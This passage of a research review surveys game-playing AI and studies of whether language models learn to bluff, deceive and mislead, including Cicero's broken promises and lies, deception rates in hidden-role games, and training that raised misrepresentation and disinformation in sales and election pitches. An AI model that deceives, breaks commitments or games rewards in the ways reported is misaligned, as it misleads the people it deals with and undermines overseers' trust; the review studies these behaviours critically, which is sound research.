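The team trained every agent from scratch on its own simulator and moved no trained policy between games, not even from Stratego to Barrage. Much of the engineering also changed, as the table shows. (An L40 is a less powerful Nvidia processor than an H100.)

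| | Stratego | Barrage | Hanabi | *Dou dizhu* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy training | 16 H100s, 7 days | 4 H100s, 12 days | 1 L40, 2 days | 4 H100s, 2 days |
| Belief model training | 4 H100s, 4 days | 1 H100, 2 days | 1 L40, 1 day | 4 H100s, 8 hours |
| Size of move network | 14.7 million parameters | 6.1 million | 5.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Simulated games per search | 1,000, stopped after 40 moves | 1,024, stopped after 10 | 10,000, played to the end | About 200 per step, played to the end |

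For Hanabi, the team borrowed its network designs from an earlier program. In *dou dizhu*, where one move can combine many cards, the program builds each move in steps and searches at every step. The general method carried over between games: self-play with a controlled amount of randomness, then a belief model, then a search that only partly adjusts the policy. People who understood each game had to design the rest.

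### A different team and a different game

Evidence for a method is stronger when people other than its inventors can use it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which two armies fight over a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Each player sees only their own squares and those next to them, plus a public count of each side's land and troops. Both players can move every half second, and capturing the enemy general wins the game. Players can feint towards one flank and attack the other, or send an army round through squares the opponent cannot see.

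The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then played on the game's public ladder for two months without being changed. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67. It beat the other top-rated human by 32 to 18. That result is less certain, because an evenly matched player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

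Straka and colleagues reused self-play with a reward only for winning or losing. They also copied the Ataraxos team's practice of training on the quarter of moves whose results differ most from the prediction. Both teams deploy a network that uses a running average of recent parameters instead of the latest ones. In Generals.io, the averaged network was 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one for most of training.

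The team left out the belief model and the search. It also had to build a simulator, a new network and a sequence of easier practice games. On a full-sized map the generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent moving at random almost never finds the enemy general. The team therefore began training with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart, and increased the distance each time the agent beat a random player in at least 60% of test games.

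Some parts of the recipe had different effects in Generals.io than in Stratego. Training on selected moves helped the program learn more from each game of Stratego. In Generals.io, the program learned about as much per game as before, but selecting moves doubled the number of training rounds it completed per day. The Ataraxos team found its schedule for shrinking the updates crucial, while Straka and colleagues got similar results from all three schedules they tried. A team with a new problem can start from this recipe but will probably need to test each part again.

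The agent also learned to estimate the hidden enemy general's location without a separate belief model. After the armies had met but before the general came into view, one component of its network focused most strongly on or next to the correct 3-by-3 block of squares 79% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the agent uses the estimate to choose its moves.

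### Poker programs that had never seen certain bets

The Generals.io and Stratego teams could train on exact copies of their games. No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, too many to train on in full, so for years poker researchers trained their programs on a simplified version that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During a real match, the program looked up the most similar situation in the simplified version.

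Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much poker programs lose because of this. They built a test opponent, called local best response, that has access to a program's strategy but not its cards.

1. It begins by treating all the private hands that the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it updates those probabilities. If the program would seldom bet with a certain hand, that hand becomes less likely after a bet.
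3. For each bet it could make, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often its own hand would win otherwise, assuming that nobody bets again.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected gain.

The test opponent follows the rules of poker, so a perfect opponent could win at least as much as it does. It won 4.02 big blinds per hand from Slumbot, the runner-up in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and 3.302 from Act1, which came third. Folding every hand would have lost only 0.75 big blinds per hand. In the competition, Slumbot had lost to the winner by only about 0.012 big blinds per hand, so matches between similar programs had barely revealed the weakness.

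Most of these losses came from grouping the cards, since the test opponent did nearly as well, and sometimes better, with bets the programs already knew. To isolate the effect of simplified betting, Lisý and Bowling tested another program that distinguished every hand but had trained with only four actions, which were to fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. The program was close to equilibrium against an opponent with the same four options, since even a perfect one could win only 90 thousandths per hand. The test opponent won 2,403 thousandths per hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds, and 1,849 with only a handful of unfamiliar sizes.

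This directly tests strategy transfer. The cards, rules and aim of the game were the same, but the frozen policy failed because opponents could make bets of other sizes.

The betting game from the earlier sections shows how rounding a bet causes such losses. Suppose that the pot is 1 and a caller has learned perfect replies to bets of 1 and 4, which are to call half the time and a fifth of the time. The caller treats any other bet as whichever of these is closer. A bettor who knows this can bet 2.4 with every winning hand and 2.6 with every losing one. The caller rounds 2.4 down to 1 and calls half the time, so a winning hand earns

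1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.2.

The caller rounds 2.6 up to 4 and calls only a fifth of the time, so a bluff earns

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2.6 = 0.28.

The bettor averages 1.24 a round, but could average at most 0.9 against a caller with perfect replies to every bet up to 4. The bettor bets 2.4 only with a winning hand, so it isn't concealing anything, but the caller can't learn this from a model in which nobody bets 2.4.

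Some programs choose randomly between the two nearest bet sizes, which removes the sharp cut-off. With this change, Lisý and Bowling's four-action program still lost 1,981 per hand.

The test is much better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) warns that the test's results vary dramatically with the bets it is allowed to make. When Lisý and Bowling restricted it to the four familiar actions, it lost 536 per hand to a program that a perfect opponent could have beaten.

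### Solving again during play

Rounding also occurs outside poker. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives the example of an auction that allows any whole-dollar bid up to $10,000, where a program might treat a bid of $150 as $200. It is better to add the actual bid to the model and solve the rest of the game again.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), by the makers of Libratus, describes how a program can respond safely to an unfamiliar bet. The best reply to the hands that the opponent probably holds isn't safe, because an opponent who foresaw it could make the same bet with other hands. The program instead runs a new calculation in which an imagined opponent, with each possible hand, can either continue after the bet or take the amount they could have earned with that hand through familiar play. It looks for a strategy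 that leaves the opponent no better off for having made the bet, whatever their hand. It repeats the process if another unfamiliar bet follows.

The same paper compares rounding an unfamiliar bet with solving again, using a smaller form of hold'em. One side could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, but the other side's model lacked the 0.75 bet. A perfect opponent could win 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a program that used the leading rounding method. Solving again instead reduced this to between 119 and 150, depending on the version.

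Libratus recalculated its strategy from the third betting round onwards. DeepStack, a program from the same period, did so at every decision and used a neural network to estimate the value of positions too far ahead to calculate. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that it beat a pool of 33 professional players by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands. In the local best response test, DeepStack won more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The test is limited, so DeepStack may have had other weaknesses, but it largely avoided the one that led to the earlier programs' heavy losses.

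A bidding or bargaining program could use the same technique when a rival names an unexpected price. The technique works because the rules already determine what any bet does, so a program can add a new bet without help. A bargaining program could not do the same if the rival responded to an offer by filing a lawsuit.

### DORA and the other players' conventions

Diplomacy raises a problem that can remain even with a perfect simulator. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them together. A unit can support another player's attack, and players usually need allies to make progress, but only one player can win outright, so they eventually have to betray some of their allies. Researchers often study "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages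 and must show their intentions through moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play. DORA played 26 games of a two-player version of Diplomacy against top human players, who could practise against it first. It scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. The researchers then trained another program solely to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of its games. Because DORA beat top players but was still easy to exploit, a good record against experts is weak evidence that a program will hold up against a determined opponent.

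In seven-player games, DORA had trouble even with opponents that were not trying to exploit it. The researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the two programs were equally strong, the single copy would score 14.3%.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
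| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the separate run | The original DORA | 3.2% |
| A self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same agent | DORA | 3.2% |

Six copies of DORA easily beat a single outsider, but one copy does slightly worse than average among players with human habits. Two versions of DORA trained from different random starting points also played poorly together. Bakhtin and colleagues think that each run settled into a different equilibrium. An order to support an attack works only if it matches the attack exactly, so allies have to agree on which unit moves and which supports. A player who follows a different arrangement from the others gets no help.

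A possible remedy is the method used to train the last agent in the table. The agent began with networks trained on human games, and during its own training it considered only moves that the human-trained network proposed. This kept it close to human conventions while it learned to play them better.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) builds the idea into the training objective. The program loses reward for straying from a policy that imitates people, much as Ataraxos does for straying from random play. Suppose people choose the first of two moves 90% of the time, and the program estimates that the second is worth 0.05 more. If the penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human play, the program chooses the second move about 15% of the time. If the penalty is only 0.01 times the divergence, it does so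 about 94% of the time. The size of the penalty reflects how closely the designer expects the other players to keep to their customs.

Meta used this approach in its no-press agent Diplodocus, which still did things that people avoid. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the impressions of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy research. In one game, Diplodocus entered an Austrian home centre early, which players would often take as an act of war. It often abandoned areas that people consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to defend. Zijlstra thought experienced players could raise their average results by copying this, but he hated the idea of throwing away a promising game to do it.

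The remedy needs a large record of human play, which online Diplomacy provides. Companies rarely publish their negotiations and armies rarely publish their plans, so an agent for those fields might have to learn the other side's conventions from very few examples.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

In 2022 Meta also introduced Cicero, which played the full game of Diplomacy, including messages in ordinary English. One part of the system planned moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original results, in which Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Newspapers credited Cicero with skill at negotiation and trickery.

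Meta emphasised its efforts to make Cicero honest. This was partly justified, since Cicero's messages were linked to its planned moves and a promise would normally match its plan at the time. But Cicero could later change its plan without telling the other player.

Park and colleagues argue in *AI Deception* (2023) that Cicero deceived people and repeatedly broke its commitments. In one game, Cicero played France and conspired with Germany to trick England. Once England believed that Cicero was protecting the North Sea, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another exchange, it claimed to have a girlfriend. A change of plan can explain some broken promises, but not a scheme agreed with a third party or a false claim about a girlfriend. These examples show that Cicero was not always honest, but they don't show how often it deceived people or whether it did so more than a human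 player would.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this in two dozen games between people and Cicero. Players marked messages they considered deceptive and guessed which opponents were AI. The researchers also trained software to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the orders players finally gave. They counted an unkept promise as a broken commitment even if the player had honestly changed plans. For persuasion, they checked whether a player dropped an initial plan for a move someone else had suggested.

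Cicero won nearly every game, including games against top players, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans. People could reliably tell which player it was. The software used to analyse the messages misread some of them, so small differences would mean little. The general finding is compatible with the examples from Park and colleagues, because Cicero could tell serious lies and yet lie less often than people do in a game that rewards betrayal.

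The researchers also tested whether Cicero needed its messages to win. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9) compared with sending random old messages. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. These results suggest that Cicero won mainly through its choice of moves, though messages might matter more to human partners.

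Unlike the Stratego and poker programs, Cicero could at least attempt a negotiation, but its victories are poor evidence of persuasive skills that might carry over to a sale or a peace talk.

More recent work has moved towards general language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any such model play the full game. After each round of messages, the software prompts the model to list the moves it has agreed to and state whether it intends to carry them out. If accurate, these statements could help distinguish lies from later changes of mind, a distinction that the debate over Cicero left unresolved. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) classifies messages by tactic, such as reassuring another player, and relates the tactics to success.

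*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) pits people against language-model agents in a different game of negotiation and conquest. Judging by their private reasoning, the standard agents sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of negotiations, and agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.2%. People still won significantly more often than the standard agents, so a willingness to deceive was clearly not enough to make those agents good negotiators. The human players bargained harder, spoke to more opponents and promised support much less often. The researchers could not calculate a comparable rate of deception for them because they did not have the players' private reasoning.

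### Why a market or a conflict is a harder test

A team that moves from one board game to another can check its simulator against the original. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked Generals.io games in theirs, and every square matched the official game on every turn. A company could replay its past negotiations too, but the records would cover only the offers people made, so they wouldn't show how a supplier would have answered a lower one.

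Games also provide enough results to tell skill from luck. A program that wins 55% of its games has to play about 400 before its win rate is two standard errors above 50%. The Generals.io agent played nearly three times that many in two months. A company that negotiates ten large contracts a year would need 40 years to reach 400, and the market would have changed by then.

Poker researchers can measure an agent's performance with fewer hands because they know the odds. Moravčík and colleagues used the probabilities of the cards and of DeepStack's own actions to remove much of the luck from their results. This cut the standard deviation by 85% and the number of hands needed by a factor of about 44. In business and defence, nobody has comparable odds for events such as a competitor's sudden bankruptcy or a change of government.

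In a conflict, even a long trial of an agent might miss the main danger, which is that an enemy has trained a program to beat it. Bakhtin and colleagues learned how exploitable DORA was by training such a program, and they published the result. An enemy would have good reason to keep its program secret and lose the early skirmishes on purpose.

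## Tests of language models trained or examined on games of deception

Researchers can measure skill transfer in language models because a model trained on poker can immediately attempt an unrelated task, which a Stratego network cannot do. The best-known experiments compared models with and without game training, but they tested whether the training improved reasoning, not whether it made the models better at bluffing or less honest.

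### From Kuhn poker to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models by self-play on Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and a simple negotiation game. They treated all three as zero-sum, so even the negotiation had a winner and a loser. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move and learned only from the result of each game. The team then tested it on eight standard sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, without giving it any practice on such questions.

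One of the models was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters and had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Self-play raised its average score from 34.0% to 44.5%, and self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%. A control copy trained to imitate 25,000 expert games, which a larger model had generated, reached only 39.7%.

Models that had already had further training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions, went from 23.9% to 25.9%. A DeepSeek model that had been trained on reasoning problems went from 60.4% to 61.8%. Some of what the base model learned from the games may be what ordinary further training teaches, such as finishing an argument and stating the answer clearly.

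Liu and colleagues think the model learned habits of reasoning from the games. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in its training, the game-playing model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values, as a poker player does when deciding whether to call, in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Calculating expected values is the habit most closely related to bluffing, and it carried over least, although many mathematics problems don't require it.

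### Format, reasoning or strategy

The same researchers tested their models against Gemini 2.0 Flash, including in games the models had not practised. Two of these were Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling, and Truth and Deception, a conversation game about misleading the other player. The table gives win rates.

| Version | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
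|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.5% | 15.6% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Random moves | 31.3% | 8.2% | – | – |
| Instruction-tuned model, no game training | 48.5% | 46.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 24.4% | 30.5% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 48.5% | 28.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Trained on negotiation | 16.8% | 39.1% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three | 53.9% | 33.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

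The base model did worse at Kuhn poker than random play, and it almost never won at Pig Dice. After practising only tic-tac-toe, it won nearly every game of Pig Dice. Tic-tac-toe has no dice and no hidden information, so the model had probably learned to answer with usable moves. An instruction-tuned model with no game training did just as well.

The table also gives little evidence that practising bluffing has a special effect. The poker specialist finished less than two percentage points ahead of the tic-tac-toe specialist in Truth and Deception, and slightly behind it in negotiation. When the three specialists played each other, the poker specialist did better than the tic-tac-toe specialist at negotiation but came last at Truth and Deception.

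In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi to train a version of Qwen3-4B that could already reason and follow instructions. The reward for format added 0.05 for each valid answer and deducted 10 for an invalid one, which also ended the game. By comparison, a hand of Kuhn poker was worth at most 2 chips.

The model improved by 28.7% at Leduc hold'em, a slightly larger poker game outside its training, and by 22.9% at a harder version of Hanabi. Some of the gain at Leduc may come from skill specific to poker. On the team's scale, a version trained only on Kuhn poker scored about 64 at Leduc when it moved first and 62 when it moved second. A version trained only on tic-tac-toe scored 58 and 28, and one trained only on Hanabi scored 37 and 55, so the results are erratic.

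Training against a fixed opponent worked much worse. A model trained on Kuhn poker against an unchanging expert still played that game fairly well, but scored zero in all five other games, including Leduc poker. It may have stopped producing valid moves in those games.

On mathematics and science questions, the model trained on all three games averaged 62.8%, up from 60.7%. The average rose more when several copies worked together, from 72.5% to 76.0% in a system where copies debate the answer and from 79.1% to 82.2% in a cooperative system. One headline result, a gain of 10 percentage points on the AIME mathematics competition, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

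Yuan and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in one set of debates. Formatting errors, repetition and similar failures fell by about 7%, while mistakes such as ignoring another participant or drifting off the task fell by 11.5%. This is decent evidence that the improvement went beyond format, but not that bluffing caused it, since the tic-tac-toe specialist did slightly better in debates than the poker specialist.

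The most useful follow-up, *GameSmith* (2026), compared several kinds of training examples from the same larger model, keeping their format and total length equal. On three of four models, examples from newly invented games improved reasoning more than either non-game examples or examples that taught only the format, so learning a format can't explain all of the improvement. But after Qwen3-4B-Base had learned from examples of SPIRAL's games, self-play on those games raised its average on 13 tests by only 1.9 percentage points, from 60.6% to 62.5%. Imitation could probably have produced much of the original 10.5-point gain.

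### Training models to read and mislead other players

Social deduction games are closer to what people mean by deception, because the players mislead each other in conversation. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest try to identify them and vote them out. In Avalon, a secret evil team tries to sabotage the good team's missions.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on social deduction games. When they rewarded only winning, learning was unreliable. In Werewolf, the model's success rate fell from a peak of about 88% during training to about 38% at the end. It is hard to tell from a win or loss alone which of a player's many statements was responsible.

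The team had more success with narrower rewards. One model rewarded for working out who was on which side in Avalon improved its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. The researchers also rewarded a player on the werewolf's side for getting others to vote for an innocent person. Every model improved at this, but the gains ranged from 2 to 29 percentage points. These models could learn to mislead, but they learned to read other players more reliably.

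Trying to persuade other players without judging them well can even be harmful. In a separate test without training, Zhang and colleagues asked models on the villagers' side to plan how they would influence the others. This cut one model's win rate from 21% to 12%. The same model won 34% of its games when it also had to write down its beliefs about who the werewolves were. All the tests took place inside the games, so they don't show whether a model that learned to steer a Werewolf vote would be better at selling a car. The results also come from an unfinished draft, in which one training curve is still a placeholder.

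### How current models play

Language models were weak poker players until recently. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes five days of play among nine chatbots. OpenAI's o3 won by being the most consistent. Most of the models played well but had trouble with bluffing, table position and basic arithmetic.

Later tests tried harder to separate skill from luck. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, run a series of contests called Game Arena. *Game Arena* (2026) describes heads-up no-limit hold'em matches in which the organisers reused deals to compare how different models played the same cards. The models also kept a long record of earlier hands, which let them adapt to an opponent. One earlier benchmark had used only about 3,800 hands per model, and another fewer than 2,000. At the start of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro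 and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in poker, Werewolf and chess, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

A model may also play well because someone has supplied the strategy. *PokerSkill* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and two Claude Opus models a library of written poker advice and retrieved relevant parts before each decision. According to its title, language models can play expert-level poker this way without training. To find out how much the library contributed, the researchers also ran it without a language model, always taking the first acceptable action. Good results from such a system suggest that equally good written advice might help a model with mergers, but they don't show that skill transfers from poker.

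Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, tested 12 language models in a hidden-role game and found that all of them would lie to pursue their goals. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes models detecting deception in Werewolf by noticing when a player's votes contradict the player's claims.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studied eight newer models in a game in which no player is told to deceive. Four players choose among four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is a "death room" where a player loses a point. A player alone in a food room earns 2 points, two who share earn 1 each, and a larger group earns nothing. Only one player knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has been told.

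The informed player acted deceptively in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. This definition of deception is broad, since it includes staying silent while someone else walks into the death room. Grok mostly stayed silent, while the two Claude models mostly proposed the death room to another player. Only one game contained a false statement about a room's safety or about what the player knew. Players were also told to maximise their score, and the informed one was told that its knowledge was secret, so a model could reasonably treat concealment as part of the rules.

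Six of the eight models became much more honest when the researchers told everyone that one unnamed player knew the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90% to 0%, and Claude Opus 5's from 100% to 18%. But the number of games with outright false statements rose from one to 42, mostly because informed players denied knowing the answer when asked. Telling the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed only Claude Opus 5's behaviour.

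Mirakhor (2026) built a version of the hidden-role game Among Us to test whether models that are willing to deceive also win by deceiving, and ran more than 8,700 games with 21 families of models. In Four Bridges, deception often wasn't necessary. The informed player ended up alone with food in 91% of games, and honest players did about as well as deceptive ones, partly because others doubted their warnings. Players who voiced doubt about an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't.

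### Whether skill in one game predicts skill in another

Models that are good at one bluffing game may be good at others because of general ability, or because their training data included a lot of text about poker. Textbooks print the solution to Kuhn poker, so a model can play it well by reproducing a memorised solution.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) generates new games so that models are less able to rely on memory. It found that models kept almost the same ranking in further games outside the original benchmark. The researchers adjusted for general ability using LMArena, a public ranking based on which chatbot answers people prefer. The adjusted correlation between the two game rankings was 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.00. In both sets of games, GPT-6 Astra did better than its LMArena rank would suggest, and Claude Fable 5.1 did worse.

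They also checked whether the ranking held best in games resembling Kuhn or Leduc poker, as would be expected if models were succeeding by recognising those games. After they controlled for other differences between the games, similarity to poker had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the scores measure something broader than memory of poker.

The result is weaker evidence of a separate skill at strategy. People on LMArena reward clear and pleasant answers as well as clever ones, so adjusting for LMArena ratings still leaves much of the effect of ordinary reasoning ability. A model that calculates carefully would do well in every game on the list, and also in tasks that involve no strategy, such as an accountancy exam. The comparison is also between different models, so it doesn't show that training one model on a game would improve its play in another.

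An overall ranking can hide large differences in what games require. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a more recent study of Game Arena, had 15 AI researchers rate how much each game demands of six abilities, then combined the ratings with each model's results to profile its strengths. The raters agreed fairly well. Such a profile is probably more useful than a single rank for someone choosing a model to bargain or plan a patrol, although it still describes only how the model plays games.

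### When the reward is winning over an audience

Inventing a product's features to sell it violates consumer law, unlike bluffing in poker, which the rules permit. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to beat a competitor in settings where deception is not an accepted tactic.

In the sales task, a model read a real Amazon product description and wrote competing pitches. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election and social media tasks worked the same way, with candidates' biographies and news articles in place of product descriptions. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

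GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and events. The table shows the share it flagged before and after the second version of the training.

| Type of message | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
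| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. In one social media post, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

Most of the individual increases are small. There were 1,024 test products, so if Qwen wrote one pitch for each, misrepresentation went from about 9 pitches to 13. Chance could easily produce that difference. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be due to chance. Llama's fall, from about 80 to 57, is borderline. Nearly all the rates moved in the same direction, which is better evidence than most of the separate figures, though the rates are not independent.

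El and Zou present the increases as a downside of competitive success, but the two are less closely linked than their summary implies. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, although the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen under the other version of the training. In the version shown above, trained Qwen won only 50.5% of sales contests against its untrained self, so its extra misrepresentation gave it almost no advantage. The main comparison is also with an untrained model, whereas a copy trained on randomly chosen pitches would have shown whether competition was responsible or whether any training on the model's own advertising has this effect.

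Using simulated customers is an obvious weakness, which the researchers partly addressed by showing people pairs of pitches that Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56%). The model had therefore learned something that persuaded real readers, but the test didn't establish whether false claims persuaded them.

Agents can learn similar behaviour without any change to their networks. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models compete for simulated contracts and then rewrite their own instructions based on what had happened. After one revision, a Qwen model's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 52% to 68%. Nobody had told the model to deceive, but it had already made at least one false claim in 88% of its sessions before the revision.

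The researchers also tried strategies from one contract on nine others. Qwen won every time with a strategy developed under instructions to deceive, and 67% of the time with one developed under instructions to be honest. They conclude that deception generalises better, but they tested too few contracts to support this, and the "honest" strategies also involved deception. Gemini and Kimi agents told to be honest made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without such guidance. GPT-4o acted as both the client and the auditor, so the results mostly show what persuades GPT-4o.

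Competition can also make a model more truthful if the audience can catch mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which one model, Alice, solved mathematics problems and another, Bob, criticised the solutions before a judge. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but as it trained to win, it went back to solving the problems correctly, apparently because that was easier than defending an error. But when they told Bob to mislead a weak judge, training didn't stop the model from inventing errors in Alice's work. In the betting game with penalties, the best amount of bluffing similarly depended on what happened when somebody called.

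### Whether learned bluffing makes a model less honest elsewhere

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the honesty of a model trained on a bluffing game with that of a copy trained on a game without bluffing, which would directly test whether bluffing carries over. SPIRAL and MARSHAL produced suitable models, including separate poker and tic-tac-toe specialists, but their benchmarks outside games covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. Moloch's Bargain measured honesty, but tested each model on the kind of task it was trained for, with new products or candidates.

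*Lies We Can See* (2026), the nearest published comparison, found no statistically significant link between how often models won as the impostor in a Minecraft version of Among Us and their scores on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. If good impostors were generally less honest, models that won more often should have scored lower on MASK. However, the study compared only 12 models, all able to process images. With so few, a correlation must be about 0.58 or stronger to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The comparison also involved no training, and a model that can deceive in a game may still answer questions truthfully.

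Other evidence suggests that models' honesty depends heavily on the situation. *When Agents Lie* reports on three models that announced their intended moves to other players in six repeated games. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deceive almost constantly in another. In the games with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements were deliberate, in the sense that the model's private plan already contained the different move. If a model's honesty can differ this much between games, bluffing learned in one game might not carry over elsewhere. The large effect of one extra sentence in Four Bridges also suggests this.

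*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also gives some reason to expect that deception learned in games could spread to other settings. It found that models became more dishonest in other situations when as little as 1% of their training examples showed bad behaviour. Those examples didn't come from games, however, and a legal bluff in poker may teach a model something quite different from an answer that harms the person asking.

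Training can also carry over in the opposite direction, from other tasks into games. Casey and colleagues took Qwen3.6-27B, which deceived in 86% of its Four Bridges games, and applied a version of honesty training that other researchers had developed outside the game. Deception fell to 6%. Another method, which adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty while it runs, reduced deception to zero at its strongest setting. These results don't show that bluffing learned in a game would carry over to other tasks as easily.

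This honesty hurt the informed player's results. It was alone with food in 80% of games before the training, 37% after it, and 27% under the strongest adjustment. The other players were different models from those in the main experiment, and they were more willing to believe a warning and quick enough to act on it. A company that trains an agent purely on profit would reward it for undoing the honesty training.

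Models can also carry lessons out of a game as written notes. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) let models keep notes on what they had learned from their own games, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accumulated elaborate advice on deceiving other players. The researchers warn that someone could use the same process to write deceptive instructions for use outside games. A developer who gives an agent one shared memory for poker and customer service could accidentally give it advice on deception that it then uses with customers.

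These findings are harder to interpret because the models were small. SPIRAL, MARSHAL and Moloch's Bargain trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the models companies now use as agents. A larger model might be better at keeping poker separate from customer service, or at noticing where a bluff would succeed. A direct test would also have to be large. If a model lies in 1% of its answers and poker training doubles that to 2%, researchers would need roughly 2,300 answers from each of two copies, one with poker training and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

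## Evidence from bargaining, bidding and trading

Language models will deceive in simulated sales and contract bids, but a business also needs to know whether deception gets better deals. A better deal can mean a higher price, a greater chance of closing, or a partner willing to deal again. An early experiment at Facebook showed that a bluff can help with one of these and hurt another.

### Feigned interest in books and hats

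In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two negotiators divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging typed messages. Each negotiator had private values for the items, and the whole set was worth 10 points to each. Their values overlapped enough that they could not both score 10, but usually differed enough for a sensible trade to help both. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

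The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. Some then practised bargaining against a frozen copy of the imitating model, with their own final score as the only reward. The researchers call this self-play, although the frozen copy did not learn. When both copies were allowed to keep learning, the messages drifted away from human language. Some agents also planned during the conversation by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five endings for each, and sending the one with the best average result.

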